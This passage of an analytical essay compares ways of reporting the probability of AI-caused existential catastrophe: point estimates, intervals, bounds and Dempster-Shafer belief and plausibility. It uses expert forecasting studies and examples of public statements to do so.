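If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. The combined belief is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, higher than either expert's own belief, and the plausibility is 1.

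If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their weights gives 0.03 for both supporting catastrophe, 0.68 for both opposing it, and 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance instead, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

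The last two rows of the table show the second case again after an analyst has discounted both experts to 30% reliability.

| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, discounted | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
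| Evidence against, discounted | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

So the same two experts can produce a combined belief of 3% or 32%. The result here depends far more on what they mean by the rest of their 100% than on whether they say 15% or 20%.

Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042. That calculation starts from even odds, so each expert's estimate, being below 50%, counts as evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 1%, and independent discoveries had raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, combining their evidence with Bayes' theorem would give a probability of about 81%.

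Both combination rules also assume the experts' evidence is independent. But experts on AI risk often rely on the same arguments and influence one another. Carlsmith, for example, says the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which resembles an average. It gives the two discounted experts a combined belief of 0.052, between their separate figures of 0.045 and 0.06.

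Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources conflict severely. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Because the rule discards everything they disagree about, the combined result is certainty that the patient has a tumour. Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes, and the fact that different rules give different answers, are an important shortcoming.

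### When belief and plausibility are not bounds

For the die, belief and plausibility are lower and upper probabilities, since the die must have at least one star and at most four. Lohn warns that combining conflicting evidence can invalidate this interpretation. If A and B hold point probabilities of 15% and 20%, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, which is lower than both of their estimates. The same thing happened in the boxer and wrestler example.

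A policymaker who hears "belief 4%, plausibility 4%" therefore can't assume that the probability of catastrophe is at most 4%. They would need to know how many experts contributed, how the analyst combined them and whether their evidence overlapped.

### Forecasters who disagree by a factor of 250

Lohn hopes that the extra questions will show where experts really disagree, and tries this out on a Forecasting Research Institute project. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it, who debated for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

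| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Lohn's factor of 250 comes from the two groups' median forecasts at the start. By the end, the medians differed by a factor of about 170 and the means by about 50, and the most worried sceptic's forecast was close to that of the least worried member of the other group. Rosenberg and colleagues had recruited participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts are in general. Lohn also sometimes describes these as forecasts of extinction, a narrower event than the one the groups considered.

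Lohn points out that the two groups could, at least mathematically, have the same 0.05% belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998].

Lohn converts these triplets to probabilities of 0.1% and 25% with the formula C/(C + N). The formula leaves out ignorance, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. For the die, it gives a star a probability of 1/3. The standard conversion in the theory of belief functions, called the *pignistic* conversion, divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes, so the probability is C + I/2, or 5/12 for the star.

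| Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% |
| Sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 49.95% |
| "At least 10%": [0.1, 0, 0.9] | 100% | 55% |

With the pignistic conversion, Lohn's triplets put the two groups a factor of two apart instead of 250. The last row shows a more serious problem with his formula, which turns "at least 10%" into certainty because the triplet assigns no weight against the catastrophe. The pignistic figure of 55% is less extreme, but it also adds an assumption that the person did not make.

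The groups could still share a belief of 0.05% under the pignistic conversion, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned group. But a probability of 0.1% would then limit the sceptics' ignorance to 0.2%, even though many participants told Rosenberg and colleagues that long-range forecasting is inherently uncertain. One sceptic called such forecasts "very unreliable".

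The mathematical possibility of a shared belief also shows very little, because Lohn's formula allows one for any two people whose probabilities are above zero. The shared belief only has to be above zero and no higher than the lower of the two probabilities. Finding out whether these groups agreed about the case for catastrophe would have required asking them.

Their reasons suggest that they didn't. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Lohn accepts that these arguments imply different levels of belief.

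The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both put the probability of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics' median probability of at least one severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. Asking about different periods and outcomes therefore helped identify part of the disagreement without any new theory of evidence.

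According to Lohn, the researchers themselves wrote in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 that future work should give more weight to alternative frameworks, including belief functions. That is a good reason to try Lohn's questions on forecasters, whose answers would be much more informative than triplets an analyst constructs from their probabilities.

### The case against using these probabilities in policy

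Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the estimates themselves, not only to their format. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify its decision to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI well enough for that purpose.

No set of past events closely resembles extinction from AI, so its probability can't be estimated by counting, as insurers do with accidents. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of smaller ones. AI has no comparable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while three-quarters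 of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the other is better. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but that is still hundreds of times the 380 questions in the tournament behind the rounding study.

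Forecasting records have not shown whether superforecasters or subject experts are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. Karger and colleagues also found that neither group had changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

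Policymakers may also misread a number. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and policymakers take only a vague fear from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This resembles choosing with a credal set, except that the second condition concerns only the bottom of the range. One reader of the essay asked whether policies should also do well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the asymmetry by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but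 it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts. They also expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, which is itself a judgement about probabilities.

### Why Carlsmith gives numbers

Carlsmith accepts much of this criticism and publishes numbers anyway. He asks readers to hold them "very lightly" and says his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. But he thinks numbers communicate his best guesses better than phrases like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive, because a critic can say which of his six probabilities is wrong and by how much. He also argues that people who try to influence the future are often betting on it, whether or not they state a forecast.

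Numbers also let people compare the value of different efforts. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wants colleagues to work on AI safety. If their research reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation depends on the size of the reduction, and a bound on the total risk may give little information about that. A lower bound of 10% doesn't show whether mathematicians can reduce the risk at all. An upper bound of 0.05% would be more useful because it would rule out a reduction of 0.1 points, which would exceed the total risk.

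Carlsmith's reasons for preferring numbers to words also allow for bounds, since a bound is a number. Someone who can defend "above 1%" but nothing more specific could report that bound, and critics would still have a definite claim to dispute. If the break-even probability for a precaution is below 1%, the bound is enough to justify the precaution.

A bound based on judgement is still open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a forecaster can invent a floor of 1% as easily as an estimate of 5%. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and that they may turn out less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. His main aim is clearer communication. The case for bounds is therefore strongest where the evidence limits the probability on only one side, or where people know that they have no opinion more specific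 than the bound.

### How people reported the risk in 2025 and 2026

Professional forecasters have mostly continued to report point probabilities, sometimes conditional ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

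| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who accepts both figures for 2100 but has no idea how fast AI will progress has an interval from 2% to 10%. This treats the two medians as one person's opinion and assumes that the risk in any intermediate scenario lies between them. Giving the scenario behind each figure is better than giving a bare "2% to 10%" because readers know when each end applies and what evidence would narrow the range.

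In formal documents, AI laboratories have tended to describe risk in words, as Anthropic did when it called the risk from its own models low. Such words bound a probability only if the writer defines them numerically, as EFSA does.

People who work at the laboratories have been more willing to give figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly given a range of 10% to 25%. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) cites Wikipedia for that range, but describes the event only as "something bad happening".

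Governments often need to make a decision more than they need an estimate. In June 2026, for example, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. For a yes-or-no choice like this, officials need to know whether the risk is above or below a threshold, and a bound can be enough if they have agreed on the threshold. Khan's 15% was a personal point estimate and did not come with a threshold.

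### What happened to "more than 10%"

Hubinger's statement was a lower bound, consistent with both 11% and 90%, and it did not cover any year after 2036. The reaction shows how quickly readers can lose such details.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the statement correctly, then described it as "a one in ten chance" and later as a greater than 10% chance of destruction "by 2030". The first change turned a lower bound into a point estimate, and the second shortened the period by about six years. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, kept the "greater than" but argued that most non-technical people hear "10%" and assume it is an expert estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, also quoted the bound, as an example of a number that people make up to avoid thinking through a complicated question.

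A point estimate can lose its time limit in the same way, but bounds and intervals also let people quote only the end that suits them. Someone who wants to alarm an audience can turn "1% to 40%" into "up to 40%", and someone who wants to reassure it can say "as low as 1%". Both phrases are accurate, but neither gives the range. Publishing a central estimate with the range would make this harder to get away with, but wouldn't prevent it.

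### Width, comparison and hidden disagreement

An interval that honestly reflects the evidence may be too wide to use. Lohn's triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] corresponds to a range from 0.1% to 99.7%, which includes the break-even probability for almost any precaution. He suggests that such high plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policies. They would for people who follow a worst-case rule such as Γ-maximin, but the pressure to act would come from the rule and the lack of evidence. On equally thin evidence, it is just as plausible that AI will *prevent* some other catastrophe, so the same reasoning could support faster development. Plausibility alone is a poor guide to which dangers deserve attention, because it is high for any danger that nobody has studied.

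One-sided bounds are also hard to compare. Carlsmith and Hubinger have both said "more than 10%", but Carlsmith meant an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, while Hubinger meant human extinction from any kind of AI by about 2036. Even if they had meant the same event, one could have had 12% in mind and the other 60%, and readers couldn't have told from the bounds whether either was more worried than the other. If both had published point probabilities for the same event, readers could have seen the difference and any later change of mind.

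Summarising a whole group can hide the disagreement in a different way. At the end of the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, the 22 forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 55%. That interval doesn't show that there were two camps, or that every sceptic was at 2% or below. A single average would also hide the camps, and at about 12% it would be six times the highest forecast from any sceptic. Bounds that all 22 people accept, such as "at most 55%", are too loose to be much use.

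People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree about what to do. One participant told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". An estimate of "at least 1%" is enough for someone who thinks this way to choose a policy, but not for someone considering a precaution that is worth taking only if the probability is above 10%.

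### One estimate in three forms

The concerned group's final forecast shows how much the format matters. The forecast is for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, as the project defined it. The last two columns apply to two precautions that would each remove the whole risk. One is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and the other only if it is above 10%.

| Form | Statement | Break-even at 1% | Break-even at 10% |
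|---|---|---|---|
| Point probability | 20% | Take it | Take it |
| Interval | 2.4% to 55% | Take it | Undecided |
| Lower bound only | At least 2.4% | Take it | Undecided |
| Upper bound only | At most 55% | Undecided | Undecided |

The point probability settles both decisions, but only because the median does not show that some members' estimates were below 10%. The interval and the lower bound lead to the same choices here, so a reader who cares only about these two precautions does not need the upper bound, which helps with neither. The sceptics' upper bound would be more useful than their lower bound. "At most 2%" is enough to reject the precaution that breaks even at 10%, but a lower bound of 0.0001% settles neither decision.

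A single statement can also combine the forms: "Eleven forecasters concerned about AI gave a median probability of 20%, with a range from 2.4% to 55%, that AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100." This is longer than "p(doom) is 20%", but readers can use whichever bound their decision requires, compare the median with the sceptics' 0.12%, and see that the range describes differences between the forecasters' estimates.
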